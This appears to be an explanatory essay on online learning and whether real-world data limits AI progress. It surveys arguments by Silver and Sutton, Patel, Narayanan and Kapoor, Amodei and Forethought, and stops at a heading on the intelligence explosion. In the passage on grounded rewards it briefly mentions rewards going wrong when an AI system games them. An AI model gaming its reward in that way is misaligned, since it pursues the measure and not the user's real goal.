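# Online learning and real-world data as a possible bottleneck for AI

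## What online learning is and where training data comes from

In online learning, a developer keeps training an AI model on data that arrives while the model acts, instead of finishing the training before putting the model to use. Most of today's AI systems are not trained this way. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns first from an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and then from practice tasks that run on computers in a data centre. The learning normally stops at release, and everyone uses the same unchanged version until a newer one replaces it.

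Researchers disagree about how much AI can improve under this arrangement. Some think that text and practice tasks leave out much of what a system would need to do most human work, and that a model could learn the rest only from real activity in offices, laboratories and factories. Others expect AI systems to become far better learners inside the data centre first, by improving their own software, and to need little outside data after that. Forecasts of the speed of AI progress depend partly on who is right, because real activity such as a clinical trial takes far longer to repeat than a simulated task, which a computer can run thousands of times a day.

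### How developers make a current model

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers rarely publish the whole training procedure, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents every stage for six open models. The largest has about 380 billion weights.

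Its training began with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training procedure changes the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The team used 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Pre-training uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. A shorter stage called mid-training continues this process on more carefully chosen material, here about 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, worked reasoning, code and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Frontier models now generally go through such a stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026).

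After that the model learns by trial and error, or reinforcement learning (RL). It acts in an RL environment, a task with a setting to act in and a way to score the result. The K2 Team used sandboxes (sealed-off computers in which a model can run code), search engines and simulated users. A verifier scored each outcome, and the training procedure made the actions that led to successful outcomes more likely. The team trained five specialist copies this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when appropriate. It then merged their weights into one model and fixed the remaining gaps with a round of training to imitate demonstrations. All of this post-training took about 13 days, fewer than five of them for RL.

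After training, a model's weights stay fixed. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1. These events were not in the training data for its model Claude Opus 5, so the company described them in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. According to the passage, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Claude "knows about them only from this notice", so it would not know about them if the notice were removed.

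### What online learning changes

In online learning, training continues after the model is released. The model acts, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted slightly. The updated model then keeps acting, so each day's data comes from a slightly different model than the previous day's. Engineers call data on-policy when it comes from the same version of the model that they are training on it. RL before release often uses the same loop, so many researchers call it "online" too, but the developer ends that training run and then releases the model. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a fictional model called Agent-2 that has no final version. It receives new weights every day, trained on data that the previous day's version generated.

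Several related ideas are often also called online learning. Continual learning means gaining new skills and knowledge over a long period without losing old ones, by whatever mechanism. A model that learns online can still fail at this if each update on today's work makes it worse at what it could do last month. In-context learning doesn't change the weights. A model that reads a firm's style guide at the start of a session can follow it until the session ends, and the notice to Claude Opus 5 works in the same way. Memory notes extend this across sessions. The system saves text about earlier work and loads it later, but the model's weights stay the same. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because researchers are also developing methods that train the contents of a session into the weights.

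In mathematics "online learning" has an older and narrower meaning, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out briefly. In each round i the learner commits to a policy πᵢ, a rule for choosing actions, and then suffers a loss ℓᵢ(πᵢ). It may revise the policy before the next round, but the losses may also change, even in the way an adversary would choose. After N rounds its average regret is

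(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π),

that is, its own average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy that anyone could have picked with hindsight. A "no-regret" algorithm drives this difference to zero as N grows. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If every fixed policy does badly, a learner can do badly for ever and have no regret.

### When the data arrives and where it comes from

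Online learning means that a model learns from data that arrives during use rather than before it. People who call for online learning often mean that models need data from the real world, outside the data centre, which is a separate demand.

Outside and inside data can each arrive before or during a model's use. Web text is outside data that arrives before use; for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that it crawled public web pages over more than two years. The K2 Team's sandboxes and simulated users supplied inside data before use. The maker of the programming tool Cursor uses outside data that arrives during use when it updates a model based on how live users respond to it. The clearest case of inside data arriving during use is the fictional Agent-2, which trains daily on video games, coding challenges and research tasks while doing research for its company. A model can therefore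 learn online entirely from simulated tasks, or learn from factory-floor recordings before release and then have its weights frozen.

Actual training sets mix these sources. Anthropic lists public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which AI models write, as training data for Claude Fable 5. Synthetic data is hard to classify as inside or outside data because much of it starts from something human. For example, some of the synthetic text in *K2-Horizon* is rewritten documents.

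The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A developer can fix outdated knowledge by retraining models more often. But if models lack knowledge that exists only in workplaces, daily updates on simulated tasks will not supply it, however well the updating works.

### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can also mean different things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a division that it credits to Herbie Bradley:

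- Data quantity is more data of a kind that the developer already holds, such as further encyclopedia articles, or further coding tasks at the same level of difficulty.
- Data quality is better examples of the same skills. Experts can write step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, or a developer can simply filter out bad pages.
- Data coverage is data on knowledge and skills that the collection does not yet contain. Forethought gives the operation of factory machines as an example, and also the building of a financial model in a spreadsheet, when the existing data holds only finished spreadsheets.

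The spreadsheet case shows that coverage can be missing even in a field with plenty of documents, because people publish results far more often than the steps that led to them. Software is unusual in keeping a record of those steps. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes a mid-training mixture that includes pull requests (proposed changes to a program), commit histories and build logs, plus a small share of recorded agent work. Training one of Nvidia's Nemotron models on 280 billion tokens of this mixture raised its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, from 11.7 to 15.7, with identical fine-tuning afterwards. The gain can't be attributed to the process records alone, because the mixture also contained whole code repositories and the model was trained on very long sequences.

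Researchers still cite a June 2024 estimate of how much human text remains, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) does. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. The figure excludes private messages and already allows for reading the same text several times. Earlier work summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as useful as fresh text, but that the gains then shrink quickly. Developers have responded partly by generating text, and about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in a corpus shared by four *K2-Horizon* models are synthetic. Developers also buy expertise. Forethought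 mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and names start-ups that turn real software into RL environments. Researchers are also trying to get more out of each token. In small-scale experiments with 200 million tokens, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) matched an ordinary training recipe with about a fifth of the data, by tuning the training more carefully and combining several models. Forethought judges that limits on quantity and quality already reduce what developers gain from larger pre-training runs, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace of progress in 2025.

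### What records leave out

More data of the same kind can't fill gaps in coverage, because records describe only what people actually did. Suppose a shop has only ever charged 10 or 12 dollars for a bag of coffee, and sold 100 bags a day at 10 dollars and 90 at 12. At 15 dollars, it would sell 75 bags a day if demand falls in a straight line, or about 79 if each 1 percent increase in price reduces sales by the same percentage. It might sell none if a café across the street charges 14 dollars for the same bag. All three possibilities fit the records, but they imply daily takings of 1,125 dollars, nearly 1,190 dollars, or nothing, compared with 1,080 dollars at the current price of 12. A few weeks of sales at 15 dollars would largely answer the question, whereas ten more years at 10 and 12 wouldn't help.

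The records may be misleading even for prices the shop has tried. If it charged 12 dollars only on busy Saturdays, the 90 bags reflect the Saturday crowd as well as the price. Still, a learner may not always need to run its own trials. Another shop may have already charged 15 dollars, and a learner with extensive data about coffee drinkers could make a decent guess.

A second argument for learning from one's own actions comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded behaviour. A driver who stays in the middle of the lane leaves no record of how to get back from the edge. When a program that copies this driver drifts to the edge, it is in a situation missing from its training data, so it makes more mistakes and drifts further. Suppose the program picks a wrong action with probability e in the situations that the expert visits, the task lasts T steps, and each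 step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the program's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as eT². The chance of making a first mistake during the task is at most about eT, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, and the expert marks the right action for each situation the learner reached. These examples are added to the earlier data, the learner trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The training data then includes situations at the edge of the lane. If the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to is e, the extra loss over T steps is at most ueT, where u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With e = 0.01,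 T = 100 and u = 1, the bounds are 100 for copying and 1 for learning with correction.

That comparison is the usual way to present the result, but it somewhat overstates the advantage of correction. At these numbers, the bound for copying is 100 over 100 steps, which allows failure at every step and so rules nothing out. Ross and colleagues also give an exact formula for one bad case, in which a program predicts a sequence and must build on its own earlier outputs. For the same e and T, it gives about 29 mistakes. The two error rates are also different quantities, since one applies to the expert's situations and the other to the learner's, which may be more varied and harder to master. And u is small only where the expert can recover. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. The method also needs an expert who is available round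 after round.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) weakened the contrast further in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They accepted the older bound for a given error rate, but asked how many recorded demonstrations a copier needs. Their copier trains with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use to learn next-token prediction. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that some setting of the copier's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, and that the copier uses the same parameters at every step, as today's language models do. Under those conditions, the probability that a copier trained on n demonstrations departs from the expert anywhere in the task shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A departure lowers the copier's total score by at most T, the length of the task, so its expected shortfall relative to the expert is on the order of T/n. This shortfall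 grows only linearly with T, even without corrections from the expert, and the paper proves that no method of consulting the expert along the way can do better in general.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copier's relative shortfall did not grow as the task got longer. Results on text generation were similar but less clear. The assumption that the expert is predictable is important, because two people will continue the same sentence differently. When experts vary, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with T², and consulting the expert does not solve this problem in general. Foster and colleagues still think that correction probably helps in practice for reasons the theory does not capture, for instance when no setting of the parameters reproduces the expert. Correction also provably helps when a learner uses separate parameters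 for each step.

The pricing problem is the stronger of the two arguments. Compounding error is a real risk, but its size depends on the learner and the task, and the corrections need not come from the outside world. When Ross and colleagues tested DAgger, a human player supplied the right moves for the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, while a planning program supplied them for *Super Mario Bros.* The shop could use a program in the same way only if someone had built a good model of its customers, and that person would already have to know what customers do when the price is 15 dollars.

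## The case that progress needs data from the real world

The coffee shop could not find out what customers do at 15 dollars by studying its records more closely. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the same point about science in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, named after the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He was answering people who expected a superhuman AI to defeat ageing soon after its invention. Kelly replied that a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates, but someone must then test it against the real thing, in ordinary time.

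The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have all recently argued that AI systems need to learn from what happens when they act. They disagree about how much this will slow progress.

### Silver and Sutton: learning from experience

Silver led the development of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that human data cannot take AI much further. Their first reason is that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the sources good enough to improve a strong system. This claim is narrower than the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, which counted all usable public text.

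Even an endless supply of human records would not include a proof that nobody has found or a material that nobody has made. An AI that learned only from the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned only from the thinking of 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's laws. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by testing their ideas against the world.

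Silver and Sutton think human judges can't fill the gap. In a common form of training, people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two, and RL then trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. A model that learns this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned by playing against itself and found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Experts scoring its moves one at a time might well have marked some of them down. Human ratings can still take a model beyond what its raters could produce, though, because people can recognise a good proof or a funny line that they couldn't have written.

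Silver and Sutton conclude that AI agents must learn mainly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. This data improves as the agent does, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would. Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

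Silver and Sutton also want the experience to come in long streams. Today's models mostly deal with short episodes and carry little from one to the next. A health assistant that follows one person's sleep and diet for months could adjust its advice to what had worked and recommend steps whose benefits only appear later. They count adapting within a context as learning, as well as changing the weights, so their argument does not strictly require online learning.

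#### Grounded rewards and who chooses them

An agent that learns from experience needs a reward, and Silver and Sutton want that reward to be "grounded", meaning that it comes from the consequences of the agent's actions. Human feedback can be grounded. If an assistant proposes a cake recipe, a user who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward. An expert who only reads the recipe and scores it does not, because nobody has baked the cake yet.

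Any single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level scheme. A neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The reward is r = f_w(s, g), where s is the measured signals, g is the user's goal, and w is the network's weights. The agent changes its behaviour at the lower level to maximise r. User feedback changes w at the upper level, so that pursuing r leaves the user more satisfied.

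Suppose the network at first gives most of the credit to steps. The agent urges long walks on a user with a sore knee, the user complains, and training moves some of the credit from steps to sleep. A wristband that takes one reading a minute supplies 10,080 readings a week, while the user might give one rating. Silver and Sutton think a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of learning in this way.

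The scheme only partly settles who chooses the signals. The user states the goal and gives feedback, but the developer decides which measurements reach the network and how the network combines them before any feedback arrives. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, sales and "likes" as well as exam results and health measurements, and a company and its customers might prefer different ones.

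The upper level also relies on human judgement again. This hardly matters for a cake, which the user can eat before rating it. But a user who follows a diet meant to prevent heart disease in thirty years must again judge it long before anyone knows whether it worked. Silver and Sutton accept that such rewards can go wrong. They expect people to correct the rewards step by step, as people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games them, but they don't guarantee perfect alignment.

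#### Whether experience must come from outside

Silver and Sutton do not think the need for experience will hold AI back much. Once agents can act widely in the world, they write, "there will be no shortage of grounded signals", and they describe the shift to learning from experience as imminent. They make an exception for physical experience. A new drug, for example, still needs trials that can't be completed overnight, and this may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

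A readily available signal isn't much use, however, if an agent gets few chances to receive it. It is easy to measure whether an online order went through. But according to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, AI has improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, partly because a shop's website will not let a thousand agents practice the same purchase.

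A more basic reply is that experience need not come from outside the data centre. AlphaProof got its experience from a proof checker, and Silver and Sutton count measurements from a materials simulator as grounded. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes AI systems that settled hundreds of important open questions, and an OpenAI system that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI has therefore gone beyond the human record in mathematics, as Silver and Sutton predicted, but no one had to run an experiment in the outside world. Many of these results came from connecting known ideas in different fields, so the human record was also less exhausted than they suggested. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because new theorems follow from axioms that people already hold, whereas the effect of a new drug can't be deduced from the medical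 literature.

The two authors have since taken different approaches to this question. Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner" that does without pre-training and imitation and learns "in a world built to teach it". This approach is stricter about avoiding human data than the 2025 paper, whose main example started from human proofs, but it suggests that an artificial world can supply the experience.

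Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake" and hold a "big world hypothesis". In this view, the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. If Sutton is right, a superlearner trained in an artificial world would still have to learn the real one after leaving it.

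### Patel: what models could learn on the job

Patel came to the question after spending probably more than a hundred hours on language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel rated the models about five out of ten at these jobs and said they did not improve with practice as a human assistant would.

The argument starts from Patel's view that workers are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A model can do some of this within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of a draft, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph became good, but it lost that understanding when the session ended.

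Patel thinks written notes don't solve the problem. If a saxophone teacher sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote down what went wrong for the next student, who had never held the instrument, no notes would enable that beginner to play Charlie Parker. Even in programming, where text captures more of the work, Anthropic's Claude Code often undid an improvement after summarising its session, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

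Developers could try to teach models the missing skills before release. Patel responded to this idea in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers were paying for RL environments that taught models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that if they won't, AI that can do most human work is not close.

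Patel illustrates the point with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher called this a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. But the answer depends partly on how that laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist's next small task will be different. Patel argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each of these tasks.

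The dilemma is not conclusive, because teaching a common skill once may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

By June 2026 Patel was arguing more specifically that developers waste the chance to improve their models through use. The most valuable information, such as what happens inside a customer's organisation and which mistakes the model tends to make there, appears only when people put the model to work. Patel estimates that developers use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to run models for users, and that almost none of it improves the models. Some skills may be learnable only from real use, since nobody can replay an election campaign or the building of a business thousands of times in a data centre.

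A context long enough to hold six months of work could keep a model from forgetting, but Patel doubts that this approach can scale. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. At that rate, an hour of video, or roughly a million tokens, would take up about 320 gigabytes. The model's weights store only about 0.075 bits for each token of training data, some 35 million times less than the context does. Patel thinks that this compression helps a learner generalise, and that lessons from work must therefore end up in the weights. Newer designs need less memory per token, and Patel doesn't see a model's architecture as the basic obstacle. The harder problem is that one user's sessions contain too little data for current methods of updating weights.

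#### Greenblatt's reply

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under the original Dwarkesh Podcast essay that people probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting, and that RL can do this too. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples for each lesson, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree that are already shrinking. Greenblatt added that a lack of learning on the job was not the main limit for most useful tasks in 2025. Software agents failed because they got confused, and learning about a particular employer would not have helped much.

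Progress over the following year supported this last point. In June 2026 Patel acknowledged that models were solving more ambitious problems over longer periods, and this improvement had come from more training before release. It is still unclear whether such training can ever make a model match an experienced employee. Patel called it an open empirical question whether training on enough simulated tasks would produce a general ability to learn any job within a session.

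#### How Patel's forecasts have moved

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, replied that he gave even odds of AI learning this well by the end of 2028. Six months later, Patel put human-level continual learning five to ten years away. In the June 2026 essay, Patel imagined an early version at the end of 2027, in which an AI works beside a user for a week, the user gives a thumbs up or down, and the developer trains the lessons of successful weeks into the shared model. Patel suggested that by then models would improve mainly through use.

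Patel's overall forecast changed sharply in November 2026. Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. *The avalanche that hit math* predicts AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

Patel still believes that models lack the learning abilities of a good employee. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot work as a video editor for Patel's podcast, and that AI remains worse than people at almost everything. But Patel's view of AI research has changed. Some developers had argued that clumsy training could produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn efficiently. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible", because the researcher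 would lack learning abilities that children have. Patel now expects roughly that outcome, because AI research offers many measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Patel thinks that automated researchers working on those targets could make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

This is a large concession. Patel now thinks that although workplaces still hold information models need, the lack of it no longer delays the research that would teach models to use it. But Patel may have been right the first time, because the evidence that changed Patel's mind comes mostly from well-defined problems, and inventing a learner that can pick up any job may not be a well-defined problem.

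### Narayanan and Kapoor: speed limits in each sector

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a better learning algorithm would leave most of the delay in place. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, by which they mean one that will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate this thesis and compare it with *AI 2027*. The part of it that concerns data runs as follows:

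1. A capable model is not yet a useful product. Companies must build applications with it, and people must adopt them and change how they work.
2. Much of the knowledge that a good application needs is tacit, which means that people in an organisation have it but have never written it down. Developers therefore have to learn from use in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy rules and business caution limit how much of this learning they can pool.
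3. Where mistakes are costly, developers can expand their trials only gradually. AlphaZero learned its games in hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades.
4. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people. Societies probably will not allow a rapid increase in such experiments for the sake of AI development, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that they should not.

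*Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on the thesis, adds that companies keep much valuable knowledge as trade secrets, so even written information may never reach a developer. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra put the data argument to Narayanan: developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

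Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how relying on old records can mislead a developer. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. This information made the tool look accurate on old records, but it isn't available yet when the tool is supposed to warn the doctor.

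The evidence for "decades" is mainly historical. Nearly forty years after Edison opened the first central power station, electricity had still hardly shown up in productivity figures. The gains came once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines, and learning how to do that took experiments across many industries. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this argument holds even if research on AI methods speeds up without limit, because it concerns what happens after invention.

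Patel rejects this account in *Thoughts on AI progress*, calling the appeal to slow adoption "cope", an excuse for models that are not yet good enough. Following the researcher Steven Byrnes, Patel argues that skilled immigrants join an economy straight away, so an AI with the same abilities should be able to as well. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and share everything one copy learned with the others. Unlike electric motors, which could not rearrange a factory, a capable AI could also help redesign the business that adopts it.

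This is a good reply to the premise about tacit knowledge if AI can already learn on the job, which Patel says it can't. It is a weaker reply to the premises about errors and experiments. If 10,000 firms each let an AI work for a month, the developer collects more than 800 years of experience, but no example of what a decision leads to after two months. A bank that wants to know whether its loans get repaid over five years must still wait five years or rely on an earlier sign that may be wrong.

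#### Amodei's estimate of the delay

Accepting these limits does not commit anyone to a forecast of decades. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed five of them in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), as factors that restrict what extra intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and machines move at rates that thinking does not change.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Amodei, like Kelly, gives particle physics as the example, where a superintelligence might do little better than to speed up the building of a larger accelerator.
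- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people restrict what anyone may try.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei expects these factors to matter most at first, and AI to help researchers get around many of them later. For example, better experimental methods can yield more information from each trial. Clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. A much better drug would show its effect sooner. Amodei guessed that AI could bring about 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the normal speed, which is far slower than thinkism would suggest but far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The tenfold figure is a judgement and is not calculated from the five factors.

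#### What Narayanan and Kapoor say in 2026

AI progress in 2026 has led Narayanan to attach a condition to the thesis. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break with past trends, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The original essay described such a break as less likely than a gradual increase in automation. Narayanan still maintains that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

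Narayanan uses software as an example in a note on figures that Anthropic published in September 2026. A year earlier, many people expected software output to grow dramatically once AI wrote nearly all the code. Narayanan writes that many teams have since reached that point, but they ship products only moderately faster and still need people. AI does the tasks that someone can specify, and people do the work in between, which is hard to specify. This is useful evidence about automation but weak evidence about data, because the remaining limit could be a lack of experience that AI will eventually gather or the time that organisations need to change.

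In the latest statement of this position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the transformation of society more than progress in AI capabilities does. They also describe some AI executives as technological determinists who think superintelligence will sweep these limits away, and they link to Amodei's essay as an example. That is a little unfair, because the essay has its own list of obstacles. The three disagree with Amodei mostly about how quickly AI can get around such obstacles.

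### Three different futures

If a developer released a model in 2028 that learned an office job in a few months, as well as a new employee does, it would set off a sudden change, according to Patel's original argument. Copies of the model would take up work across the economy and pool their lessons, so a single model would soon be learning almost every job. Patel wrote in 2025 that such a system might become superintelligent quite rapidly, even with no further improvement in its algorithms.

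If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the same release would have slower effects. A hospital would let the model handle paperwork long before it let the model choose treatments, and a bank might refuse to share what its copies of the model had learned. Some sectors would change within a few years and others over decades.

Silver and Sutton would expect progress even before such a release. If they are right, agents should already be overtaking people wherever the results of an action arrive quickly and a sensor or computer can measure them, as with a building's energy use. Agents should improve more slowly in work such as drug development, where each result takes months or years.

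Different observations would count against each argument. Silver and Sutton's argument would have a problem if agents stalled in fields full of fast, reliable measurements. Patel's thesis would look weak if models with fixed weights took over most office work using only what fits in their context. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity would fail if hospitals, banks and courts reorganised themselves around AI within two or three years of a capable model's release.

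## The case that a data centre can supply what is needed first

The leading AI developers are trying to build a model with fixed weights that can learn an unfamiliar job within one session, which is roughly what would count against Patel's thesis. According to Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, they plan to train a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied RL environments. They expect it to acquire general problem-solving skills, such as how to keep making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Models need about a million times as much data as people do during this training. Supporters reply that a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of user sessions, so the model's speed of learning within a session is what matters.

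### A bet on varied practice

Amodei gave a developer's account of the bet early in 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. When Patel questioned the need to teach models particular tools, Amodei answered that Anthropic does not try to cover every skill, and compared RL with pre-training. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, learned from a small collection of fiction and did not predict other kinds of text well. GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. RL also began narrowly, with mathematics competitions, and Amodei expects it to generalise as developers add code and many other tasks.

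In-context learning would supply what broad training did not. A context of a million tokens holds as much as a person could read in days or weeks. Amodei thought that broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he was not certain, and said that Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

Amodei's evidence came mainly from programming. Users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can read the company's code at the start of a session. Patel objected that few other jobs have such a complete written record. Amodei had some doubt about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, but reported that models already generalised substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

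Amodei also remarked that a model can get worse in long contexts if its developer trained it on shorter ones. Patel later inferred, less hopefully, that if practice on short tasks does not prepare a model for long ones, practice on office tasks may not prepare it to build a business. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. Experiments can test how far RL generalises, but the argument that follows requires only that it generalise as far as AI research.

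### Forethought's three phases

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, wrote *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, as the byline in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026) confirms. Davidson accepts that today's algorithms would need an enormous number of examples to learn every job. But AI systems that are good enough at AI research could invent an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and companies could then collect those examples fairly quickly. The argument divides future progress into three phases, which would overlap in practice:

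1. Scaling continues much as it does now, until AI systems match people at AI research.
2. A software intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster with little growth in computing hardware. They become far better at AI research, though not necessarily at other work.
3. In broad deployment, AI systems learn thousands of particular jobs from data about those jobs.

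#### Reaching human level at AI research

Davidson is least confident about the first phase. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. If RL continues to generalise poorly, they may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the research process. Davidson thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

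Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects a longer delay. Reed argues in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a mid-2026 news article in Transformer, that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, from designing experiments to running huge computing clusters and producing chips. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Developers would need months of recordings before they could start, their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could add up to several years.

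A software intelligence explosion does not require AI to make chips, so the TSMC example is not a good test of Davidson's argument. Reed's point about research skills is more relevant, and it has some support from companies that build RL environments. Peter McIntyre, who runs one called Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce experts and that anyone who tries to do it too quickly will "just produce slop". AI companies have responded by raising their spending on outside data to billions of dollars a year.

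AI research also has an advantage over other jobs because the work happens inside the AI company. If a model designs poor experiments, the company can see exactly what went wrong. With help from its own experts, it can have AI systems think for a long time to write better demonstrations, or build an environment that trains the missing skill. In this one occupation, a developer can collect the real-world data that Patel and Reed call for without asking outsiders.

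#### Starting the explosion

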